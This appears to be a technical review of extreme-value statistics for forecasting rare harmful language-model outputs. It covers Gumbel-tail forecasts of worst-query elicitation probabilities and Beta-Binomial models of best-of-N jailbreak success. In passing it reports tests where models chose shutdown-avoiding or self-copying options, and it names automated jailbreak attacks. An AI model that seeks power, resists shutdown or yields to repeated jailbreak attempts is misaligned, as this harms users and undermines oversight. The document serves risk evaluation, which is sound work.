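# Tail shape of language model logits and elicitation probabilities: what the evidence shows

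## Tail shape and the model scores it describes

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users then send billions of queries a day. A failure can therefore be too rare to appear in testing and still happen every day in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a forecasting method to address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If each of a million daily queries has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, the model produces one harmful answer a day on average, but a test of a thousand such queries has a 99.9% chance of finding none. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about atypical behaviour in general.

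Plain repeated sampling requires too much computation to be feasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Forecasters therefore give each test query a risk score, look at how quickly high scores become rarer as they increase, and extrapolate that pattern to scores above any seen in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model so that this kind of extrapolation from a small set of tasks is accurate.

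The weak point in forecasting rare high scores is the assumption about how quickly scores become rarer as they rise, which statisticians call tail shape. The frequency of high scores can fall exponentially, fall more slowly as a power of the score, or reach zero at a maximum score. A thousand queries may look much the same in all three cases, while the forecasts for the worst query in a billion differ enormously. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that classifies these shapes. Which one describes language model scores has to be determined empirically, and studies point to different answers.

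### Four scores and what varies in each

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw number, called the output logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over the vocabulary. A token with a high logit can therefore still have a low log-probability if another token has a higher logit. The log-probability of a whole sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

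Apart from rounding noise, the logit and log-probability are fixed for a given query and piece of text. They vary randomly only because the query is drawn at random. A statement about the tail of either one therefore refers to a population of queries, each weighted by how often it occurs.

The elicitation probability is the probability that one sampled response to a fixed query shows the target behaviour. Models normally pick each next token at random, so the same query can draw a refusal thousands of times and dangerous instructions once. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model always chose its likeliest next token, 1.6% of the queries got a harmful response. With 10,000 random samples per query, 74% got at least one. Although the responses are random, each query has a single elicitation probability, so what varies across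 the population is again the query. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries.

Researchers have to estimate a query's elicitation probability. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model's log-probabilities. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 responses per query and estimated the probability by counting, which adds noise. With 100 responses, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.01, and a query whose true probability is 0.001 gets an estimate of zero about nine times in ten.

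A classifier score is the number that a second model assigns to a response. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) gave each of four models 30,000 prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection, sampled one completion per prompt, and scored each completion from 0 to 1 with the toxicity classifier Detoxify. Both the prompt and the completion are random, so the population consists of prompt–completion pairs. A high score might come from a prompt that reliably produces toxic text or from a rare toxic completion of a mild prompt, and one completion per prompt is not enough to tell which.

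Each tail depends on both the model and the population of queries. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances by prompting another model, and a different generator could well have given the same target model a different tail. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a query could shift its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

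### The theorems and the three types

Draw n independent scores from one population and call the largest M. As n grows, M usually drifts upward, so the theory first shifts and rescales it. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, set out the classical result, which goes back to Fisher and Tippett in 1928 and Gnedenko in 1943. Suppose there are constants a > 0 and b, depending on n, for which (M − b)/a settles down to a fixed distribution that is not a single point. Then, up to a further shift and stretch, that distribution has the form

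G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

or exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ = 0. The number ξ (xi) is the tail index. It plays a role for maxima a little like that of the bell curve for averages, except that the theorem does not guarantee that the maximum settles down at all. Populations that lead to the same type of limit form that type's domain of attraction.

A test yields only one maximum, which wastes most of the data. The counterpart theorem uses every exceedance, meaning every score above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amount by which a score X exceeds u approximately follows

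P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or exp(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ depends on the threshold, while ξ is the same number as in the theorem for maxima. Its sign gives the type.

| Type | Tail index | Far out in the tail | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | exceedances fall off exponentially | Gaussian, lognormal |
| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | the chance of exceeding x falls like the power x^(−1/ξ) | Student-t with v degrees of freedom, ξ = 1/v |
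| Weibull | ξ < 0 | scores stop at a finite upper end | Beta with parameters p and q, ξ = −1/q |

The value for the Student-t appears in *Estimating Extreme Value Index by Subsampling for Massive Datasets with Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2020). The other examples come from Seifert (2023), in *Characterization of valid auxiliary functions for representations of extreme value distributions*, who also stresses how mixed the Gumbel class is. The Gaussian tail falls faster than an exponential. The lognormal tail falls more slowly than any exponential, though faster than any power. Some Gumbel-type distributions even have a finite upper end, so a ceiling on a score does not by itself make the score Weibull-type. (The Weibull distribution that engineers use for component lifetimes is, confusingly, of Gumbel type.)

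The generalized Pareto distribution is convenient for forecasting because raising the threshold u changes σ but not ξ. The level that scores exceed m times less often than they exceed u is u + σ(m^ξ − 1)/ξ, or u + σ log m when ξ = 0. If ten scores in a test of a thousand queries exceed u, a one-in-a-billion score is ten million times rarer than an exceedance. That score lies about 16σ above u when ξ = 0, just under 5σ above it when ξ = −0.2, and about 121σ above it when ξ = 0.2. None of these values of ξ is unusual, yet the largest distance is about 25 times the smallest.

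### Local shape

Both theorems concern a limit that data never reach. The survival function S(x) is the probability that a score exceeds x, and f(x) is the density. The hazard, f/S, is the density of scores just above x among those that exceed x. The local shape at x is the derivative of the hazard's reciprocal, S/f. For an exponential tail, the hazard is constant, so the local shape is zero everywhere. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the local shape equals ξ everywhere. For most other smooth distributions, it changes with x and approaches ξ only far into the tail, sometimes extremely slowly.

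R. L. Smith showed in 1987 that a generalized Pareto distribution with the local shape can fit the exceedances over a finite threshold better than one with the limiting ξ. A sample contains only scores at finite levels, so a fit to it estimates the local shape. Collecting more exceedances over the same threshold only makes that estimate more precise. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, demonstrated this with simulated samples far larger than most practical ones, using ten million exceedances for the Gaussian and a million for the other distributions. The table gives results for thresholds at the 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles.

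| Distribution | Local shape | Fitted ξ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.27, −0.20, −0.13 | −0.12, −0.12, −0.09 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.22 | 0 |
| Student-t, 6 degrees of freedom (absolute value) | 0.00, 0.05, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the limit, the Gaussian and lognormal are both Gumbel-type, and only the Student-t has a power-law tail. Yet these fits make the Gaussian look bounded and give the lognormal the heaviest tail of the three. Going further into the tail corrects this only slowly. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) derives a local shape of roughly −1/x² for the Gaussian, which is still about −0.03 at the one-in-a-billion level. The same effect can suggest a false maximum age in a model of human lifetimes discussed in *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021). The model's limiting tail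 is exponential, but exceedances over a somewhat lower threshold are better matched by a negative ξ, which implies a finite maximum.

For short extrapolations, the local shape is more useful than the limiting one. With lognormal data and a threshold at the 95% quantile, Belzile and Davison found that using the correct limiting value, ξ = 0, gave an estimate of the 99.9% quantile that was only 68% of its true size, while using the fitted value gave an error of about 0.1%. Long extrapolations are a problem because the fit assumes that ξ stays constant above the threshold, when it keeps drifting. For this reason, Belzile and Davison, in their earlier paper, call bias inevitable in extrapolations far beyond the data.

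### A finite number of prompts

A more basic difficulty with assigning language models a tail type is that their scores have a maximum. Every model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, there are around 10^5000 possible prompts. Some prompt therefore has the highest logit, and some prompt has the highest elicitation probability. Classifier scores also have a maximum, because responses have a maximum length too.

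Taken literally, this puts all these scores outside all three domains of attraction. If a population has a largest value that can be drawn with positive probability, the maximum of a big enough sample is almost certain to equal that value, leaving no spread for a limiting distribution to describe. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) covers this case. Discrete scores with no largest value can also fall outside all three domains. *Discrete Extremes* (2017) gives the Poisson and geometric distributions as examples, so the generalized Pareto approximation need not hold for them.

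For logits the objection is mostly theoretical, because 10^5000 prompts are enough to treat the distribution as continuous at any rarity that a deployment will reach. It becomes a practical problem sooner for coarse scores. The judge that Angell and colleagues used to grade single responses gives only five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which are too few to estimate a tail index.

To call a score Gumbel-type, Fréchet-type or Weibull-type is only to say which curve fits over a stated range of rarity, for example from the one-in-a-hundred query to the one-in-a-hundred-thousand query. Jones and colleagues could check about this range with their 100,000 queries per substance. A forecast for a billion queries goes four orders of magnitude beyond it.

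### Four readings of the evidence

Work on language models so far supports four readings:

- The tail is exponential: Jones and colleagues treat the highest elicitation probabilities as Gumbel-type once they have transformed each probability p into an elicitation score, −log(−log p), and they extrapolate along a straight line, which they call the Gumbel-tail method.
- The tail is bounded: Feng and colleagues (2026), in work that Zhou summarises, predict the success of many repeated jailbreak attempts with a Beta-Binomial model, and a Beta distribution of success rates is Weibull-type.
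- The tail is heavier than Gaussian: *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* links overestimates of rare events to heavy-tailed, outlier-dominated activations, the internal values from which a model computes its logits.
- Current data cannot fix the shape: Zhou finds that estimates of ξ from toxicity scores change with the sample size, the threshold and the scale on which one expresses the score.

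Researchers have argued explicitly for only the first and last readings. The bounded reading is inferred from the distribution that Feng and colleagues chose for their model, and the heavier-than-Gaussian reading is inferred from how estimation methods model activations and where those methods go wrong.

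## The case for exponential tails: forecasts from the highest elicitation probabilities

The case for exponential tails rests mostly on one set of experiments, published in February 2025 by Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic. Their Gumbel-tail method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test. The line holds only where the tail is close to exponential, so accurate forecasts from it are evidence for an exponential tail, though other tail shapes can also produce them.

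### How the forecast works

Each query's elicitation probability p first becomes an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. The inner step, −log p, gives a positive number that shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. The outer step spreads these numbers over the whole number line and reverses their order, so that riskier queries score higher. A query with a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer scores about −3.0, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores −1.9. An even chance gives 0.4 and a 99% chance gives 4.6. The six orders of magnitude at the bottom take up only a quarter of the room between an even chance and 99%, so a tail that is exponential in ψ has a different form on other scales.

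The next step is to estimate, for each of the ten highest scores, what share of all queries would exceed it. In a test of m queries, the i-th highest score gets the estimate i/(m + 1), a convention that *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* infers from one of the original plots. With 1,000 queries, the top score therefore stands for roughly the one-in-a-thousand level and the tenth for the one-in-a-hundred level. An ordinary least-squares fit through the ten points gives the line

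log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

The line comes from the Gumbel distribution. With location μ and scale β, its survival function is S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)). Far out in the tail, the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε for small ε. So log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

To forecast, let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and putting this into the line gives

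−log n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with log n − b, but their previous line implies log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* uses the plus sign.

Undoing the transform turns the forecast into a statement about p:

−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

The negative log-probability of the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries, so the forecast probability can approach 1 but never exceed it.

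### A worked forecast

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, log p is −20 for the query at the top 1% and −16 for the query at the top 0.1%, and the scores between them lie exactly on the line. The elicitation scores are then −log 20 = −3.00 and −log 16 = −2.77, and the logarithms of the shares are −4.61 and −6.91. This gives a slope a of about −10.3 and b of about −35.5. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.5 and the formula gives Q = −2.33, so −log p is 10.24 and the probability is 3.6 in 100,000.

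Going from 1% to 0.1% multiplied −log p by 0.8. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.8 again, giving the sequence 16, 12.8, 10.24.

With the reversed sign, the formula would give a probability of 99% here. The sign error is almost certainly only in the printed formula, because the average absolute errors in the published forecasts for this kind of probability were all below 0.02.

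The forecast in the example also depends heavily on a few scores. The table shows how it changes when log p at the top 0.1% is raised or lowered by one unit.

| Rarity of the query | log p = −15 at top 0.1% | log p = −16 | log p = −17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 (in the test) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One in 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One in a billion | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

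A gap of less than a factor of ten in the test grows to more than a factor of forty at 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues list this sensitivity to the particular test set as a limitation of the method.

### Why expect a Gumbel tail?

Jones and colleagues give two reasons. One is an analogy with scaling laws for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. There, the logarithm of the model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power or data grows. The loss is itself a negative log-probability. Taking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimization, they argue, with each extra query playing the part of an extra training step. That suggests

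−log(−log of the largest p among n queries) ≈ a log n + b,

with constants unrelated to those of the fitted line. If the largest score grows in this way, the scores have an exponential tail.

This is more a motivation than an argument. Training changes a model step by step to lower its loss, whereas sampling queries just keeps the best of n independent draws. How fast the best draw improves as n grows depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, which is the point in question.

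Their other reason is that many distributions are of Gumbel type, but the limit theorem gives no reason to prefer that type to the other two for language models. They also say that a straight line fits the tail of any distribution whose maxima tend to a Gumbel. This is true over a short stretch far enough into the tail, but some Gumbel-type tails are curved, so a line extended over a long stretch can be badly wrong. For example, a line through the 1% and 0.1% points of a Gaussian puts the one-in-a-billion score at 7.7 standard deviations, but the true value is 6.0.

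So the method requires log S to stay nearly straight from the test to the deployment. Gumbel type alone doesn't guarantee this, and only data can show whether it holds.

### What the misuse experiments measured

Of the 19 misuse topics in the main experiments, ten were chemical and nine biological. From the 100,000 queries generated for each, Jones and colleagues removed those that already contained the key piece of information, to imitate an attacker who does not have it. They used three different measurements as the elicitation probability, and the results are easy to misread if one runs them together:

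- Fixed output: the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but leaves out every other wording of the same information.
- Keyword: the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the query and the words before it. These probabilities are much larger. They describe an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.
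- Any correct answer: the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. This is closest to what a developer cares about and by far the most expensive. It is still a stand-in, since an answer can contain the word and be of no use.

The forecasts cover worst-query risk and two other quantities. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when n queries are each sampled once. It equals 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over the n queries, where p is each query's elicitation probability.

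The comparison method is a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores in the test, using their mean and standard deviation, and computes the expected maximum from that. (It is called log-normal because −log p is lognormal if the score ψ is normal.) Typical queries therefore determine the baseline's forecast for extreme ones, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the top ten scores. A normal distribution is also of Gumbel type, so the comparison is between two fitting methods, not two tail types.

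The table gives the mean absolute error in powers of ten, averaged over test and deployment sizes. The last three rows come from a separate set of experiments on multiple-choice questions.

| Forecast | Probability measured | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed output | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Aggregate risk | Fixed output | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.80 | 3.66 |
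| Worst-query risk | Any correct answer | 0.17 | not available |
| Behaviour frequency | Any correct answer | 0.76 | not available |
| Worst-query risk | Misaligned choice, one question | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency | Misaligned choice, one question | 1.05 | 4.10 |
| Worst-query risk | Misaligned choice, sets of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |

### Worst-query risk for fixed outputs

The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. Jones and colleagues divided each pool of queries into as many non-overlapping pairs of test and deployment sets as possible and made a forecast for each pair.

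The Gumbel-tail method's average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. More test data reduced the method's error considerably but hardly improved the baseline. With 1,000 test queries, the method's error was between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten, depending on the deployment size.

The Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. In their public summary, Jones and colleagues report a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A pool of 100,000 queries allows only one such split, so with 19 topics and four models, the 86% covers at most 76 forecasts.

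With 100 test queries, the Gumbel-tail error was 2.15 for deployments of 10,000 but 1.33 for deployments of 90,000, even though Jones and colleagues write that both methods get worse as deployments grow. Longer extrapolations should not be easier. The small number of splits may also explain this result, since the longest extrapolations were tested on the fewest cases.

The direction of the errors matters for safety because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the true risk 34% of the time, while the baseline underestimated it 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts tend to be too high.

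Some of this upward bias comes from the method itself, according to the analysis in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The method estimates S, the share of queries that score above the i-th highest of m scores, as i/(m + 1), which is correct on average. But the line is fitted to log S, and the true log S is on average lower than the logarithm of the estimate, especially for the top score. The fitted scores therefore rise too fast as queries get rarer. Regressing log S on the score, instead of the score on log S, raises the forecast further. Even when the tail is perfectly exponential, using 44 queries to forecast the maximum of 891 gives a result that is, on average, as high as the expected maximum of about 2,400 queries.

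Random error is much larger than this bias. In the same setting, with a perfectly exponential tail, the root-mean-square error is about 3.2 times the rise in score when queries become e times rarer. With the slope of the worked example, an error of that size shifts a twentyfold extrapolation by 1.4 to 1.9 powers of ten. Jones and colleagues found errors about this large, so noise in ten data points could account for much of them. This noise also makes any single forecast a weak test of the tail's shape.

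### Behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

Fixed sentences have such low probabilities that few queries would cross a threshold like 0.5. On the line in the worked example, only about one query in 10¹⁷ does. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast behaviour frequency from keyword probabilities, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew 1,000 random test sets per topic and made forecasts only where the behaviour was rarer than one in m, too rare to expect in a test of m queries.

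As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method's error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's rose from 3.31 to 4.04. More data made the baseline worse because its normal curve has the wrong shape in the tail, which a more precise fit to typical queries does not correct. A modest underestimate of extreme scores also becomes an enormous underestimate of how many queries exceed a threshold. The Gumbel-tail method has its clearest advantage in these results. Averaging the logarithms of its forecasts over many test sets halved its error to about 0.4, so much of the error came from chance in which queries were sampled.

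For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing from the pool with replacement. This slightly understates the risk for deployments of more than 100,000 queries, because resampling can't add new extreme queries. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up.

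### Sampled answers

These results could be an artefact of scoring one fixed sentence. To check, Jones and colleagues ran their smaller sampling experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting the answers that contained the keyword. They kept only the topics where no query in a first batch of 100 had reached a probability of 0.5, because a developer doesn't need a forecast once the failure has appeared. They then used 10,000 queries, and raised the number of answers per query from 100 to 500 for topics where fewer than ten queries had produced an answer with the keyword.

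They also plotted the highest elicitation probabilities against the number of queries. Many of the curves became roughly straight once the number of queries was large enough, but some did not. They say the curves for combined scores on the multiple-choice questions tended to follow the expected pattern. They judged all of this by eye and left a formal test of which extreme-value type fits each set of scores to future work.

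The forecasts of worst-query risk did well, with a mean error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in testing gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten. The log-normal baseline was not competitive because too many queries had an estimated probability of zero. The forecasts' mean absolute error in the probability itself is 0.172 in the paper's main text but 0.12 in its appendix.

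The drop from 1.7 to 0.17 is weak evidence about the tail, though. Many of the probabilities in this experiment were large, and a probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves less room for error in powers of ten. The extrapolations were also shorter. Deployments ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 queries, so the longest extrapolation was by a factor of 100, and some deployments were no larger than the test.

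When the worst test query had an elicitation probability below 0.5 and the worst deployment query had one above 0.5, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This hit rate is the most practical result, but a developer would also need to know how often the method predicts crossings that don't happen.

### Misaligned choices

The remaining experiments tested ordinary use instead of dangerous questions. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each question had one misaligned option, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose it. The system prompt varied across the population.

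On single questions, the Gumbel-tail method had a mean absolute error of 0.05 in the probability of the worst case, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the harder cases, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, the error was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the baseline. The baseline's forecasts were too low about 90% of the time, compared with about 25% for the Gumbel-tail method.

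The Gumbel-tail method's advantage mostly disappeared when Jones and colleagues combined questions. They drew random sets of ten and scored each system prompt by the mean, geometric mean or minimum of its ten probabilities. The baseline had a slightly smaller absolute error (0.06 against 0.07), and the Gumbel-tail method had a slightly smaller logarithmic error (0.10 against 0.14). Although the average errors were similar, they differed in direction, and the baseline's forecasts were still too low about 80% of the time. Jones and colleagues also caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended work.

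One practical test was whether the forecast could help a team searching for harmful queries choose between generating many with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. The forecasts were again too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

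That drift matters for their intended use. Their longest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three orders of magnitude. They suggest that reaching billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on the plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest range they checked. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same population and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

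### Later tests

The method did poorly in its most direct later test, reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026). The queries were 85,601 real user prompts labeled toxic in the public WildChat collection. The risk score was the probability that a model's reply begins with a word from a list of offensive words. The models were six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and five of Google's Gemma 3, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

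With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven models. At the deployment size where a model's forecast was worst, the true worst-query probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently more or less accurate for larger models.

Errors of this size are consistent with the earlier results, where the average miss was a factor of 50, and eight of the eleven models missed by less than that. But these forecasts were all too low, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts had tended to be too high, which is the safer error. The comparison is harsh on the method because it uses only 44 prompts, less than half as many as the smallest test in the original experiments, and because picking each model's worst deployment size selects for large errors. Still, a simple bias explains only part of the error, since a correction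 fitted on other sets of prompts reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.4 to 4.3 in Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Such underestimates can occur when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest. If one prompt in a few hundred is of this kind, a test of 44 prompts will usually contain none, and the line will be fitted only to ordinary prompts. This may happen less often with queries from a single generator, as in the original experiments, than with real traffic. But the same method can also overestimate on real prompts. With 5,000 WildChat prompts in the test and 50,000 in the deployment, its forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores, including a harmful-word probability and a toxicity rating.

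Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the reliance on hand-written target sentences, by estimating the probability that the target model gives any answer a judge model rates as harmful. They sampled answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model and counting harmful answers. They used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful queries to predict the highest risk posed by any query in the other 70%, and predicted it well. But the held-out set was only a little over twice as large and contained rewordings of the same 309 questions, so this hardly tests extrapolation into the tail.

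Work on newer models has mostly avoided the question of tail shape. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study excessively long responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. They find the level that a fixed share of prompts exceeds, generate new prompts above that level, and repeat. This lets them calculate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones they can measure, without fitting a line to the tail. However, the prompt population is artificial, built from random points in another model's vocabulary space, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

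OpenAI uses a different method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. Their forecasts for GPT-5-series models were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though the worst for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. OpenAI has started to use the method before releases, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Counting works only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set the limit of detection at about 0.003% of replies, or one in 33,000. The Gumbel-tail method is for failures rarer than that.

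No laboratory appears to have published a Gumbel-tail forecast in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The published tests of the method cover Claude models from 2024 and small to mid-sized open models from 2025, all well behind the systems now in use. Applying the method to current models would take some extra work because many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of a fixed answer then depends on that chain, so it can't be computed in a single pass. Angell and colleagues sketch how their sampling method could average over these chains, but they have not yet tried it.

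## The case for a bounded tail: success rates under repeated sampling

The Gumbel-tail method maps each elicitation probability onto the whole number line before fitting a tail. A simpler choice is to keep the probability p between 0 and 1 and model how it varies across queries with a Beta distribution, which has a bounded tail of Weibull type. Researchers who study repeated attempts at the same task often do this. Their forecasts are accurate, but the accuracy comes mostly from the queries with the lowest probabilities, at the opposite end of the distribution from the worst query.

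### The Beta model

The Beta distribution has the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β are positive numbers and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The number α controls the density near 0, and β controls it near 1. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit towards 0, so a large share of queries almost never succeed. When β is large, very few queries come close to certain success.

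Near p = 1 the factor p^(α−1) is practically 1, so the density is proportional to (1−p)^(β−1). Integrating it from p up to 1 gives the survival function:

S(p) ≈ (1−p)^β / (β · B(α, β)).

Dividing the survival function S by the density f gives S/f ≈ (1−p)/β. The derivative of this ratio is the local shape, which stays at −1/β all the way to p = 1. The tail is therefore Weibull-type with ξ = −1/β, although the same tail is exponential in the elicitation score. In a large population, ten times as many queries shrink the gap between the highest elicitation probability and 1 by a factor of 10^(1/β), which is 10 when β = 1 and only 1.8 when β = 4.

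A Beta distribution gives p a Weibull-type tail because its density behaves like a power of 1−p near 1. The ceiling at 1 alone does not guarantee this type. If the log-odds of p are normally distributed, p can still come arbitrarily close to 1, but its density there falls faster than any power of 1−p, so the tail is of Gumbel type.

Researchers see counts of successes, not probabilities. If p has a Beta distribution and the n attempts at each query are independent, the chance of k successes is

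P(k) = (n choose k) · B(k+α, n−k+β) / B(α, β).

This is the Beta-Binomial distribution. Fitting α and β through this formula accounts for counting noise, whereas fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed rates k/n would treat that noise as real differences between queries.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the Beta-Binomial model to predict how often an attacker succeeds at least once in N attempts. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test of model safety, and combined three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges into 12 set-ups. In each set-up they made 10,000 attempts per request. They fitted the Beta-Binomial model to 100 of those attempts and predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least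 once in 1,000 attempts.

Each attempt reran the whole attack, including its random changes to the prompt, so p in this experiment is an average over many prompts, not the elicitation probability of one fixed query.

The Beta-Binomial predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline put each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1−p)^N. Its predictions were too low because this formula treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. The Beta-Binomial predictions were also too low in nine of the 12 set-ups, though by much less.

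Under the Beta model, the share of requests that still fail after N attempts is

E[(1−p)^N] ≈ (Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)) · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The version that Feng and colleagues found best in most cases drops the constant in front. It measures the share still failing after n attempts and multiplies it by (n/N)^α. If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, for example, it predicts that 6.3% will be unbroken after 1,000.

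The most accurate forecasts come from this formula, which doesn't contain β, the parameter that gives the tail index. Their accuracy therefore provides very little evidence about β.

The fitted values of β do imply tail indices. The table gives them for each attack and target, with one value per judge.

| Attack | Target | Fitted β | Implied ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.44, 0.50 | −2.27, −2.00 |
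| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67, 0.77 | −1.49, −1.30 |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 2.14, 2.10 | −0.47, −0.48 |
| Text augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.31, 16.16 | −0.07, −0.06 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.94, 4.04 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.55, 7.76 | −0.18, −0.13 |

Every Beta distribution has a negative ξ, so the minus signs would have appeared whatever the data. The size of ξ changes little with the judge but a great deal with the attack and the target, which suggests that harmful answers have no single tail index. The four ADV-LLM values are hard to check by the usual means, because the standard-error formula that Zhou uses for estimates of ξ holds only when ξ is above −1/2, that is, when β is above 2.

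### Was the fit tested near 1?

Feng and colleagues tested the overall fit by comparing the real counts with counts simulated from the fitted model and by running chi-squared tests. Nine of the 12 set-ups passed at the 5% level. The researchers attributed the misfits to borderline p-values or to more requests with success rates near 0 or 1 than the model predicts. A surplus near 1 is the misfit that would matter most for the worst query, but they did not test that region separately.

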